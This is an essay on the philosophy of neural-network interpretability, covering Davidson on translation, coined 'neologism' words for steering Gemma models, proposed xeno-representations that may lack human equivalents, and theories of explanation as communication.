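That leaves languages that we can translate only in part. Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

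We can't tell what someone means without knowing what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson thought the only way to start is to assume that the speaker is right about most things and to match their sentences with the circumstances in which they accept them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. We can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement, so we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours. Davidson did not conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because he thought that if it makes no sense to call two schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same either.

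Suppose a network that sorts film reviews marks "not bad at all" as negative. We could say that it misjudged the review, or that it correctly applied a concept slightly different from ours. Davidson held that no evidence can force us to choose between descriptions like these. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses Davidson's argument against the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who proposes that language models build coherent worlds of their own, closed off from ours.

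Davidson's argument applies only partly to networks, because it is about speakers, who accept some sentences and reject others. A chatbot does something like this, but a pattern of activations in one of its middle layers does not. If nobody could interpret that pattern, the argument would imply only that it was not speech, and the pattern might still control what the network did. Davidson also accepted that translation can fail for particular words, and one such failure may ruin an explanation if the missing word names the cause.

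### Whether a network lives in the same world

To match sentences with circumstances, an interpreter has to know which circumstances matter. When someone says "cow", the causes include a cow, the light reflected from it, the signals in the speaker's nerves and, much earlier, the Big Bang. In *Externalisms*, Davidson argued that singling out one of these causes takes a second creature. Two people looking at a cow receive different light rays and have different nerve signals, but the two chains of causes meet at the cow. Davidson called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating an object from two positions.

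The second creature also makes it possible to speak of a mistake, because each can learn what the other usually says and when, and notice when the other departs from it. Otherwise, if one of them said "cow" in front of a fake cow, an onlooker could simply say that it responds to both cows and fake cows. Davidson compared this to two lionesses cornering a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness. He believed that thought and language required this kind of triangle, though it might not be enough to produce them.

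Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, distinguishes two ways Davidson used triangulation. Davidson used it to settle what a thought is about, as with the cow, and to argue that only someone who communicates with another speaker can have the concept of objective truth. It is less clear when this social element entered his work. Davidson wrote in a footnote that he had at first meant the common cause of a single speaker's responses, but Verheggen (2018) argues in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* that his view was social from the start. On either reading, an interpreter has to be able to see what a speaker is responding to.

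A network trained only on text has encountered cows only through sentences that mention them. People who had seen cows wrote many of those sentences, so cows are among the causes of what the network writes. Most people know about volcanoes in much the same way. But they have seen mountains and fire, and they learned the words for these from people who were looking at them too, whereas the network learned none of its words that way.

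Davidson himself did not think typed answers were enough to show that a computer thinks. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed crediting a computer with thought if an interrogator could not tell its answers from a person's. Davidson objected that the interrogator can't see what in the world causes the answers, and so can't tell whether the computer means anything by them. He also thought that meaning something requires a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects.

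The condition is easier to meet when the subject is text. If a user pastes in a paragraph with a spelling mistake, the user and the model both respond to it, and each can respond to what the other writes about it. The same is true of a computer program or the written record of a chess game. A model that takes in photographs can respond to the same picture of a cow as its user. So a network may share enough of the world with us for some conversations but not others.

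Researchers who examine a network from the inside have a different difficulty, because they observe it rather than converse with it. Davidson said that when he watched a lioness on her own, he decided what she was attending to by what caught his own attention. The team that studied the curve detectors guarded against this by testing them on artificial curves, but "curve" was still a category that people had chosen.

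### Reasons to expect common concepts

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are more hopeful than Davidson about machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they start from externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In one well-known version, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to him, even if we have false beliefs about him. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove the parts of such theories that fit only humans and apply the rest to AI systems, such as a program that rates a bank customer's credit risk. What the rating is about would then depend partly on the program's history and surroundings, so nobody could work it out from the weights alone.

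This may explain how a network's output can be about something in the world, but it does not show that people have a concept of the same thing. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth put forward, gives a reason to expect that they often will. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learner will arrive at many of the same concepts because the same summaries help them make predictions. For example, the air trapped in a radiator affects the rest of the house through its volume and temperature, and hardly at all through the positions of its individual molecules. Anyone or anything that has to predict how warm the room will get should therefore keep track of the volume and temperature and ignore the rest.

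That would make "rabbit" a good guess for the linguist, since a rabbit's parts mostly move together. The argument is weaker for concepts that depend on human purposes, such as "rude" or "weekend". A network with far more memory than a person might also benefit from summaries that no person could use. Measurement can partly settle whether networks arrive at human concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Optimism is the weaker view that people could come to understand the concepts that matter in a network, even if the network doesn't already have human concepts. They use the term "alien concepts" only for those that affect a network's behaviour and that people could never understand, however good the explanation.

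They state a strong and a weak form of the conjecture. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that falls within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In the weak form, people can understand most of it. They offer no argument for either form, but they think their field can succeed only if the weak form is true, and that researchers should reconsider what they are doing if someone refutes the weak form.

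Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the strong form on the fact that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another can. They hope for a similar result about understanding, that any intelligence in a certain class could understand any other in it. But running a program is not the same as understanding it, as Lillicrap and Kording showed with their image recogniser. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave defining the class to future work, so nobody can yet check whether a person and a large network would both belong to it.

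The weak form is easier to believe but less useful. One suggestion is that "most" might refer to the share of variation in a network's behaviour that people can account for. A network could score 99% on that measure while all its dangerous mistakes fell in the remaining 1%.

### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two sets that only partly overlap, and they expect that even the shared concepts would turn out to differ if we looked closely.

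Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a concept that may belong only to *M* from the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and the program went on to win. The researchers suggest that some general pattern lay behind the move and that nobody has yet worked out what it was.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people coin words for such concepts, and for human concepts they want to teach to machines. A good word is general enough to be useful on many occasions but specific enough to be informative. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. They think that a complete account of every weight in a network gives too much detail, and that tests of its outputs give too little.

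A new word can also protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation tracked whether text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment*ₘ*, with the *m* for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has examined. Davidson would presumably say that we could also describe the unit as tracking ordinary sentiment with some errors. The choice of description still matters in practice, because a researcher who labels the unit "sentiment" has less reason to look for exceptions.

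Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that larger models will close the gap by themselves. Models once struggled to write a coherent paragraph and now write poems and computer code, so the overlap between *H* and *M* seems to be growing. They reply that people still can't reason about why a meaningless change to a prompt sometimes transforms the response. They also expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, because a machine that can do what no person can may have concepts that no person has. This is plausible, but greater skill alone doesn't imply new concepts, since a calculator is better than anyone at long division even though it uses a method that children learn at school.

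Another objection is that we have all the words we need, because we can always describe something unfamiliar by combining familiar words. They concede that a description may exist for any machine concept, though it might be long and awkward, but they argue that people can't do much with it. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time one came up, and we could hardly form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

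This brings them close to Davidson, who never claimed that translations would be short. The remaining disagreement is about how much length matters. It matters a lot for explanation, because a person can follow only so much at once, and a paragraph that replaces one word leaves less room for the rest.

### Training a word

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it then processes in its layers. Hewitt and colleagues add one new word to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, *E*. They then use the word in ordinary instructions, such as "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", followed by a request containing the new word. For each instruction they supply one response that they want and one that they don't. A training algorithm searches for the embedding that solves

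min over *E*:  average of *L*(*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂)

where *x* is an instruction containing the new word, *y*₁ is the wanted response and *y*₂ is the unwanted one. The penalty *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to produce *y*₁ relative to *y*₂. In early trials, both responses became less likely and the model's writing fell apart, so they added a term that rewards making *y*₁ more likely in its own right.

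Training changes only the numbers in *E*. All the model's weights stay fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the text doesn't contain the word. This also means that the word can only get the model to do something it could already do.

They first tried this on response length, using Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. When asked for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000, Gemma never hit the target on the test instructions. They trained a replacement for the word "ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", using 700 instructions and responses of the right length from a stronger model. With the new word, Gemma met the limits much more often. Its tiramisu recipe, which had been 344 words short of the 600-word minimum, now reached the required length, though it listed two cups of ladyfingers as an ingredient and never used them.

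Their second word was for variety. They asked Gemma to pick a whole number from 1 to 9, and counted how many attempts it needed to hit a number fixed in advance. Random guessing succeeds within *n* attempts with probability 1 − (8/9)*ⁿ*, which is 69% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 40. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of hitting the number even after 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied and raised this chance considerably.

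People already understood length and variety, but the third experiment tried to capture what Gemma itself rated as good. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and scored them from 1 to 5. Hewitt and colleagues then trained a word, good*ₘ*, using the highest-scoring response to each instruction as the wanted one and the lowest-scoring as the unwanted one. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to responses requested as "extremely good*ₘ*" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good*ₘ*". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most responses a 4.

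The words "extremely not" had played no part in the training, so the new word combined with ordinary English to some extent. The "extremely good*ₘ*" tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the "extremely not good*ₘ*" response refused to give a recipe on the grounds that it might be unsafe. Gemma had often given its own refusals the lowest scores. This is a discovery about Gemma, although a person could have made it by reading the scores.

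### Words that only models share

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They also asked the model what the new words meant, and it could often answer, although nobody had trained it on definitions.

To check an answer, they put it into the instruction in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the results below, 0% means the model behaved as it normally does and 100% means it matched the training examples. For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the examples of short answers averaged 90, so an average of about 438 words would score 50%.

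| What the word was trained to request | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

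The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but Gemini, a stronger model, wrote them by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into an instruction. Davidson raised a similar problem when he imagined learning about the language of Pluto from a Saturnian who could translate it, and asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. Plug-in evaluation gives a partial answer, since a useless translation should have no effect.

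However, a description can have the right effect and still mislead a person. The examples of wrong answers came from a model instructed to get the facts wrong. The description that scored 127% calls for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. Gibberish is not a correct answer, but someone who read that description would misunderstand what the examples had in common.

In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word it had learned for one-sentence answers. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. When the researchers then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a Gemini model from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the new word. Hewitt and colleagues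 call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means something like "brief" to both models but not to people.

Other odd synonyms may be left over from the starting point of the training. The training has to start from an existing embedding, and for four of the seven words this was the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word that requests frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none of them had much effect.

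### Whether control shows understanding

People can make Gemini brief by typing "Give me a lack answer" without understanding why "lack" has this effect, and at present nobody seems to understand why. Similarly, a tenant can know that turning a valve warms the radiator without knowing what the valve does.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept doesn't guarantee that we understand it, and that new words work best for concepts just beyond what a person already knows. But their test of a successful word is whether people can use it to communicate something useful, such as an instruction that the model follows. When the word is for length or flattery, passing this test shows that the model has learned what people meant, but it shows nothing new about the people, who already understood both concepts.

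The later study offers a more revealing case. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "likely", for answers that Gemini scores as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. People can define this concept but don't have it in any fuller sense. When the researchers asked for a "likely" answer, Gemma gave one 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they showed it five examples instead. So people can now request a property they could not recognise, which gives them control with hardly any understanding.

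*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a stricter condition for sharing a word. Suppose a person turns knobs that change the size, shape and colour of an object in a picture, and watches the numbers inside a network. The person can call one of those numbers "size" if it depends only on the size knob and if, on average, it always rises or always falls as the size increases. If small, medium and large objects produced 2, 9 and 5, the number might contain all the information about size, but a person would struggle to see that it did.

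Networks often fail the first part. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained to report an object's shape and size. Its numbers for these also revealed the object's position in the picture, which anyone relying on the label "size" would have missed. The word "likely" seems to have a similar fault. When people asked for likely answers, 63% of the answers were also short. But "likely" doesn't simply mean "short", because only 4% were short when people asked for answers that were both likely and full of numbers.

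It also matters whether a word works in new sentences, since a word that works in only one is more like a password. For five of the simple concepts, Hewitt and colleagues trained words in a single sentence pattern. The words scored 101% in that pattern, 75% on average across several phrasings, and 52% when an instruction combined two of the words. Training on sixteen patterns raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%, which is good evidence that the model can use the words flexibly.

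No comparable evidence exists for people. Computer programs and a language model did all the scoring, and no one checked what a human reader had learned. Researchers could do this without much difficulty. They could show people some responses that are good*ₘ* and some that are not, then ask them to sort new ones and to predict what Gemma will write when someone uses the word in an unfamiliar request. These tests roughly match the two roles that Freiesleben gives to a concept, sorting cases and helping with a task. Someone who did well on both would understand the word, not just be able to type it. The AlphaZero chess study, which Hewitt and colleagues cite in support of their view, tested four leading grandmasters in this way, but it used no new words.

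## The view that some of what a network represents has no human equivalent

Hewitt and colleagues proposed new words for machine concepts because they expected that people could learn what the words stand for. That may not always be possible. A network could rely on a distinction that matches no human concept, and researchers might find it, measure it and switch it off without ever being able to say what it distinguishes.

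Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". A xeno-representation is something for which people have no adequate concept. The term doesn't refer to a network being cleverer than people, having bad goals or coming up with ideas that nobody would have thought of, because people could understand all of those once someone described them.

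They write *M* for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are whatever remains:

*X* = *M* \ *H*

*H* covers only part of what is in the model, so it excludes human concepts that the model lacks. Under this definition, *X* may be empty.

### Why some distinctions might have no match

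Training rewards a network for predicting well, and a distinction can improve predictions whether or not it makes sense to people. Pierucci and colleagues expect language models to share many human concepts, since they learn mostly from human writing. But they see no reason why every useful distinction should be one that people already make.

Another reason for this view is that some networks take input unlike anything people sense. An electronic nose is an array of gas sensors whose signals rise and fall over time, and a network can learn to recognise smells from the shapes of those signals. People have no sense that works like this, and many languages have few words even for the smells people know.

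Networks that learn to cooperate with one another may also develop categories that differ from human ones. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Kottur and colleagues in which programs developed a private code. The code made them nearly perfect at a shared task, but people found it hard to interpret. This is suggestive, though an unfamiliar code can still express distinctions that people already make.

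Researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside networks, but this is weaker evidence against the view if they find only what they look for. Barez and colleagues, for instance, define a feature by its link to a particular concept. Other methods don't start from a chosen concept, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many of the features they extract are not straightforward to interpret.

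Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a case where a representation with no human equivalent would matter. People in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why, so researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, a new one, or a cause that fits no existing category. In the last case, people would hardly know what sort of thing to look for.

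Davidson would have objected that we could have no grounds for believing in a concept that we couldn't translate. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system was sorting things even if none of our categories sorted them the same way. They add that Davidson's method of translation depends on a speaker's beliefs and desires, which an AI system may not have. Researchers who study networks also have evidence that was unavailable to Davidson's interpreter, because they can change a pattern of activations and show that it has an effect before anyone has translated it.

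### Finding a representation without saying what it means

For Pierucci and colleagues, researchers *designate* a representation when they can say which one they mean, for instance by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it. They *interpret* it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. Researchers can designate a representation without interpreting it, just as a tenant can identify a knocking in the pipes by when and where it happens, and stop it by closing a valve, without knowing what is knocking.

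A candidate xeno-representation has three marks:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

Testing for the second mark takes careful experiments, because almost any large change to a network's activations will disrupt the network. Pierucci and colleagues recommend comparing the change with random changes of the same size, and testing its effects on data not used to find the structure. They also cite Menon and colleagues, who found patterns that matched recognisable features of the input but had little influence on the computation.

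All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. In one, a single feature is active for a deceptive promise, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, a late step that changes the result of a computer program, and a deceptive cadence, in which a piece of music seems about to come to rest and then moves to an unexpected chord. A person might label the feature "expectation violation". But the model might be tracking something narrower. If the feature were inactive for most surprises, the label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

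The third mark is the weakest, because it shows only that people have failed to interpret the candidate so far. The network that multiplies modulo 113 looked unintelligible, and might well have seemed a good candidate, until researchers tried a different version of the Fourier transform. No one could find a single label for the unit that responds to cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees either, but it may simply contribute to several ordinary representations. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

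Whether another of their examples, Echoid, counts as a xeno-representation depends on what "adequate" means. Activating Echoid makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe this regularity completely. Echoid isn't a xeno-representation if a complete description is adequate. But if people must already have had the concept, then Echoid is one, and some xeno-representations are concepts that anyone could learn quickly.

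### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions among a network's states than people have descriptions. The network's state at any point in its processing is a list of activations (*z*₁, …, *zₘ*), and a property is any set of states. The states whose third activation is above 0.5 form one property, and so does an arbitrary collection of states.

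A description is a finite string of symbols, so every possible description fits on one endless list, starting with the strings of one symbol, then those of two, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection countable if it fits on a list like this. Georg Cantor proved that if there are infinitely many states, their properties are not countable.

To see why, number the descriptions that pick out a property, choose a different state for each, and write down which states each property includes:

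| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property described by 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Property described by 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Property described by 3 | no | yes | no |
| New property | no | no | yes |

The new property reverses each answer on the diagonal, so yes, yes, no becomes no, no, yes. It therefore differs from the first property on state 1, from the second on state 2, and so on. No description on the list fits it, so some properties have no finite description.

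The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a pendulum. An idealised pendulum's angle and speed can each take infinitely many values, so nearly all its properties are indescribable too. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a pendulum as an example of a system people can describe compactly, since an equation and the starting conditions are enough to work out its whole motion. The indescribable properties are arbitrary collections of angles and speeds, which have nothing to do with how it swings.

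Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most properties of a network are just as irrelevant. They say that only experiments can show whether trained models use representations beyond human concepts.

However, no experiment could find a representation that has no finite description. A trained network's weights are a finite list of numbers, and together with the network's design they determine everything it computes. Any property the network uses therefore has a finite description, such as "the states for which this calculation gives a result above 0.5". The procedure researchers use to locate a representation also describes it finitely. Any xeno-representation that researchers could find is therefore one of the describable properties, and Cantor's proof doesn't show whether any such representations exist.

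Real networks have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with *N* states has 2*ᴺ* properties, and a long enough list could describe any of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the gap then becomes one of length. The gap is still huge, even for a small network. Twenty units that can only be on or off have about a million possible states, and nearly all the properties of those states would take more than 220,000 letters and spaces to describe, about the length of a short novel.

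But these are again mostly arbitrary properties. The important question is whether a person could grasp descriptions of the few that a trained network uses. Such a description would have to be short, but not every short description would do. A zip file is shorter than the document it was made from but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, not obviously easier to understand. We can't find out which networks have such descriptions by counting properties. Nanda and colleagues found that theirs did by reverse-engineering it.

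### Concepts that people lack and concepts they could never have

Saying that no human concept fits something a network represents could mean that nobody has the right concept yet, or that nobody ever could. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for the second case. There are other machine concepts that people don't naturally have but could learn with effort, translation or a good explanation.

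The term "alien concepts" often has a looser meaning. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, for example, uses it for concepts that models derive from data, and describes how models can explain them in English.

Pierucci and colleagues move between the two claims. They write of dimensions of meaning "unavailable to humans", but they also say they don't aim to declare anything permanently unknowable. They hope researchers will progress from locating a representation to translating part of it and, where possible, understanding it. Their three marks can support only the weaker claim, because somebody might still be able to form a concept that nobody has managed to form so far.

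In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund also distinguishes two ways a language could be alien. The first is to have words like "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. This is a bizarre way to sort things, yet one sentence defines it. Eklund thinks some words of this sort might be too strange for people to learn in practice. They would still apply to some things and not to others, as ordinary words do. A language would be alien in a deeper way if it had nothing like names and predicates, or if its sentences couldn't be true or false.

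The feature for deceptive promises and cadences is strange only in the way that "grue" is. People know that it sorts cases, so they could try to learn it from examples, as Cappelen and Dever suggest for the unknown factor in the town. If that failed, Cappelen and Dever think people might still communicate by *bridging*, which means using the nearest concept they have. For example, on some philosophical views "I am in pain" and "ouch" differ in meaning because the first reports a pain and the second expresses one, but someone who treats them as equivalent will usually communicate successfully. People could also try *integration*, in which they adopt a new word and let the AI system's sorting determine what it applies to. This resembles Hewitt and colleagues' proposal and has the same weakness, which is that people could use the word without understanding it.

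Nobody has yet identified a concept that is clearly alien in the strict sense. It is hard to see how experiments alone could identify one, because the evidence would be repeated failures to understand it. An argument about the limits of human thought might do better, but it would have to account for how notebooks, computers and generations of teachers extend those limits.

### Stand-ins for concepts

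A pattern of activations might also be hard to translate because it is less than a concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that networks develop what he calls functional concept proxies, stand-ins that have the same effects as concepts in one set of tasks but not in some others.

Boge thinks that having a concept, even in a modest sense, requires linking it to other concepts, and that whoever has it can keep adding links. A student who first hears of epigenetics may know only that it sounds like genetics, but over time she connects it with prions, diabetes and antibiotics. An image network may label dogs accurately without having connected dogs with legs, fur and ears. It would then do badly on a slightly different task that depended on those connections.

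This argument applies better to a network that only labels images than to a current language model, which can discuss how dogs relate to legs, leads and vets. Boge himself expected the case for real concepts to grow stronger as networks took in several kinds of input. Freiesleben, who allows that someone can partly have a concept, could describe many of these proxies as concepts a network has learned imperfectly.

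Even so, some candidate xeno-representations may be proxies, meaning crude stand-ins for ordinary human concepts. Suppose researchers find a stable structure that looks like "dog" in one set of pictures and like something else in another. Pierucci and colleagues would treat the shifting labels as a sign that people may lack the concept, but a proxy for "dog" would produce shifting labels too.

Boge doesn't think proxies are always crude. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him, and researchers use his name for networks that rely on accidental clues. Boge's "Actually Smart Hans" is instead a network that succeeds because it has picked up a real and general feature of the data for which no human has a concept "(yet)". In a 2020 contest, the program AlphaFold2 predicted protein shapes to within experimental accuracy in two thirds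 of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said AlphaFold had improved people's predictions without directly improving their understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Discussions of alien minds often quote the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him" (trans. Elizabeth Anscombe). Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, describes critics who take this to mean that lions' minds are closed to us, and who complain that Wittgenstein should have observed some animals. Sandis thinks such readings lose sight of what the remark was about.

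Just before it, Wittgenstein describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions. The traveller has mastered the language but still can't understand the people, because the traveller doesn't share the way of life in which their words and gestures have a point. Wittgenstein says the difficulty isn't that their private thoughts are hidden. Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat, which Pierucci and colleagues offer as a parallel, is different because it concerns experience.

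If the lion is like the people of that country, the remark casts doubt on the idea that a representation's meaning is a hidden object that better instruments will reveal. Researchers can already read every activation in a network, but they often don't know how the network uses a pattern of activations. A chatbot's words mostly have human uses, in recipes, letters and arguments, so people can start understanding them from those uses. A pattern in a middle layer is used only in the calculations that follow it, and no person takes part in those. People can still study these calculations and may come to understand them, as a traveller may come to understand the country after living there for years.

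### Whether location, triggers and effects are enough

Pierucci and colleagues think people can understand a representation without translating it. They imagine one that is strongly active for a certain collection of mathematical proofs, musical passages and social interactions. It lies close to some known representations and far from others. Increasing it changes the model's word choice and plans, and suppressing it removes those effects. Researchers who knew all this would still be unable to say briefly what it represents.

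The researchers could still tell someone why the model answered one request differently from another. "This representation was active the first time and not the second" gives one cause of one difference, which is what Miller found people usually want. If the researchers also traced how the request activated the representation and what happened next, their account could meet all four conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set for mechanistic interpretability, since none requires the parts to have familiar names. Geneticists similarly mapped genes along chromosomes decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of, and used their maps to explain why some traits tend to be inherited together.

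But the geneticists could also predict the offspring of new crosses. Researchers who know a representation's effects can predict what will happen if they increase it. If they otherwise have only a list of its triggers, they have to run the model to find out whether a new piece of music will activate it. They can explain how the representation led to the answer, but not why this piece activated it when a very similar one didn't.

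Suppose one of them studied enough examples to guess correctly about new pieces and predict how the model would respond to them. She would then have the concept in Freiesleben's sense. If she could also teach a colleague to do this, the representation would have a human equivalent, even if its only name was a number.

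## Is an explanation between people a transfer of knowledge?

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations between people are transfers of knowledge, and experiments suggest that people often learn less from an explanation than they think. Miller's survey describes explanation as such a transfer, and the plumber's explanation seems to fit that description. The plumber knew that air had collected in the radiator, and after he told the tenant, they both knew. If explaining always worked like this, a network could explain something only if it had knowledge to pass on.

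### Causes, information and acts

Suppose a teaspoon of salt settles at the bottom of a beaker of water instead of dissolving. We can say that a chemist explained this to her audience, or that the saturation of the water explains it. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, uses this example to introduce the view of the philosopher Carl Craver, who thinks the second kind of explanation is basic and what chemists say is "downstream" of it. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counts Wesley Salmon as another defender of this view. On their account, the air would have explained the cold radiator even if nobody had called a plumber. Similarly, a network's behaviour would have an explanation even if nobody could follow it.

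David Lewis, whom Miller quotes, put more weight on information. He thought an explainer conveys information about an event's causal history, which can be very specific or very abstract. The tenant learns something about the same history from "air has collected at the top" as from "something is keeping the hot water out". Lewis also called the complete truth about that history "the whole explanation", but no one receives more than a small part of it. His account fits the idea of a transfer best, because something the explainer has ends up with the recipient. But it doesn't specify which part to pass on, since the name of the factory that made the radiator is also information about its causal history.

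Peter Achinstein based his account of explanation on the act of explaining, and thought that whether an explanation is good depends on both the explainer and the audience. Potochnik agrees, and argues that an explanation has to produce understanding in the people who asked for it. She thinks the audience's interests even help determine which facts are the explanation.

Her example is the vampire bat. Bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for others that found nothing. Suppose two biologists ask why bats share food selectively instead of not sharing at all. One studies natural selection and wants to know how sharing benefits the bat that shares. The answer is that a hungry bat can easily starve, so a bat that shares benefits when others share with it later. The other studies inheritance and wants to know whether bats are born sharing or learn it from the bats that raise them. Potochnik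 says an answer covering both would be worse for either biologist. She also thinks it would be wrong as an explanation, because the details about inheritance would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on them.

The example shows that the audience affects which causes are worth mentioning, but not that the longer answer is wrong, since a careful speaker could say which cause does what. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, explain a similar case more simply. After a fatal road accident, a doctor cites bleeding, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder faulty brakes and a town planner tall shrubs at the corner. All four describe parts of one causal story, and each picks the part their listeners need. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a similar position on machine learning. He accepts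 that explanations should depend on their audience to some extent, but he thinks complete dependence would threaten their objectivity.

### Choosing what to say

Harding and colleagues turn this idea into a mathematical model. In their model, a listener asks why something happened. He considers several causal stories possible and must make a decision that depends on which is true. "The house burned down because of the drought" tells him only that the drought was one of the causes. A helpful speaker picks the true statement that will lead him to the best decision, while allowing for the effort a long or complicated statement takes.

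Their main example is a thatched house that caught fire during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but he knows so little about fires that he thinks four possibilities equally likely. His own roof nearby is thatched too, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Harding and colleagues give his options these values:

| What it takes to start a fire | Replace the roof | Keep the roof |
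|---|---|---|
| Thatch, whatever the weather | 0 | −1 |
| Drought, whatever the roof | 0 | 1 |
| Thatch and drought together | 0 | −1 |
| Either thatch or drought | 0 | −1 |

In fact the fire needed both. Alice knows this but has time to mention only one cause. "Because of the thatch" would rule out the second row, and "because of the drought" would rule out the first. Both statements are true and each rules out one of the four possibilities, so they contain the same amount of information.

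They aren't equally useful, however. Before Alice speaks, the average value of keeping the roof is (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. If she mentions the thatch it falls to −1, and if she mentions the drought it rises to −0.33. The model assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. In a simple version, the chance that Bob replaces his roof is

1 / (1 + *eᵛ*)

where *v* is the average value of keeping it. This gives 62% with no explanation, 73% if Alice mentions the thatch and 58% if she mentions the drought. Bob ought to replace the roof, so if he takes her words at face value, the true statement about the drought leaves him slightly worse off than silence would. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much better the listener does with it than without it.

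If Alice doesn't know what Bob has to decide, she can try to make him better at answering what-if questions, which ask how things would have turned out if something had been different. Suppose that 10% of houses are thatched and half of all summers are dry. If a fire needs both a thatched roof and a dry summer, changing the roof makes a difference in half of all cases, while changing the weather makes a difference only for the 10% of houses with thatch. Alice should therefore mention the thatch. If either cause is enough on its own, changing the weather makes a difference for the 90% of houses without thatch, while changing the roof still makes a difference only half the time, so she should mention the drought. People in experiments tend to choose the same way, citing the unusual cause when an event needed both and the usual one when either would have been enough.

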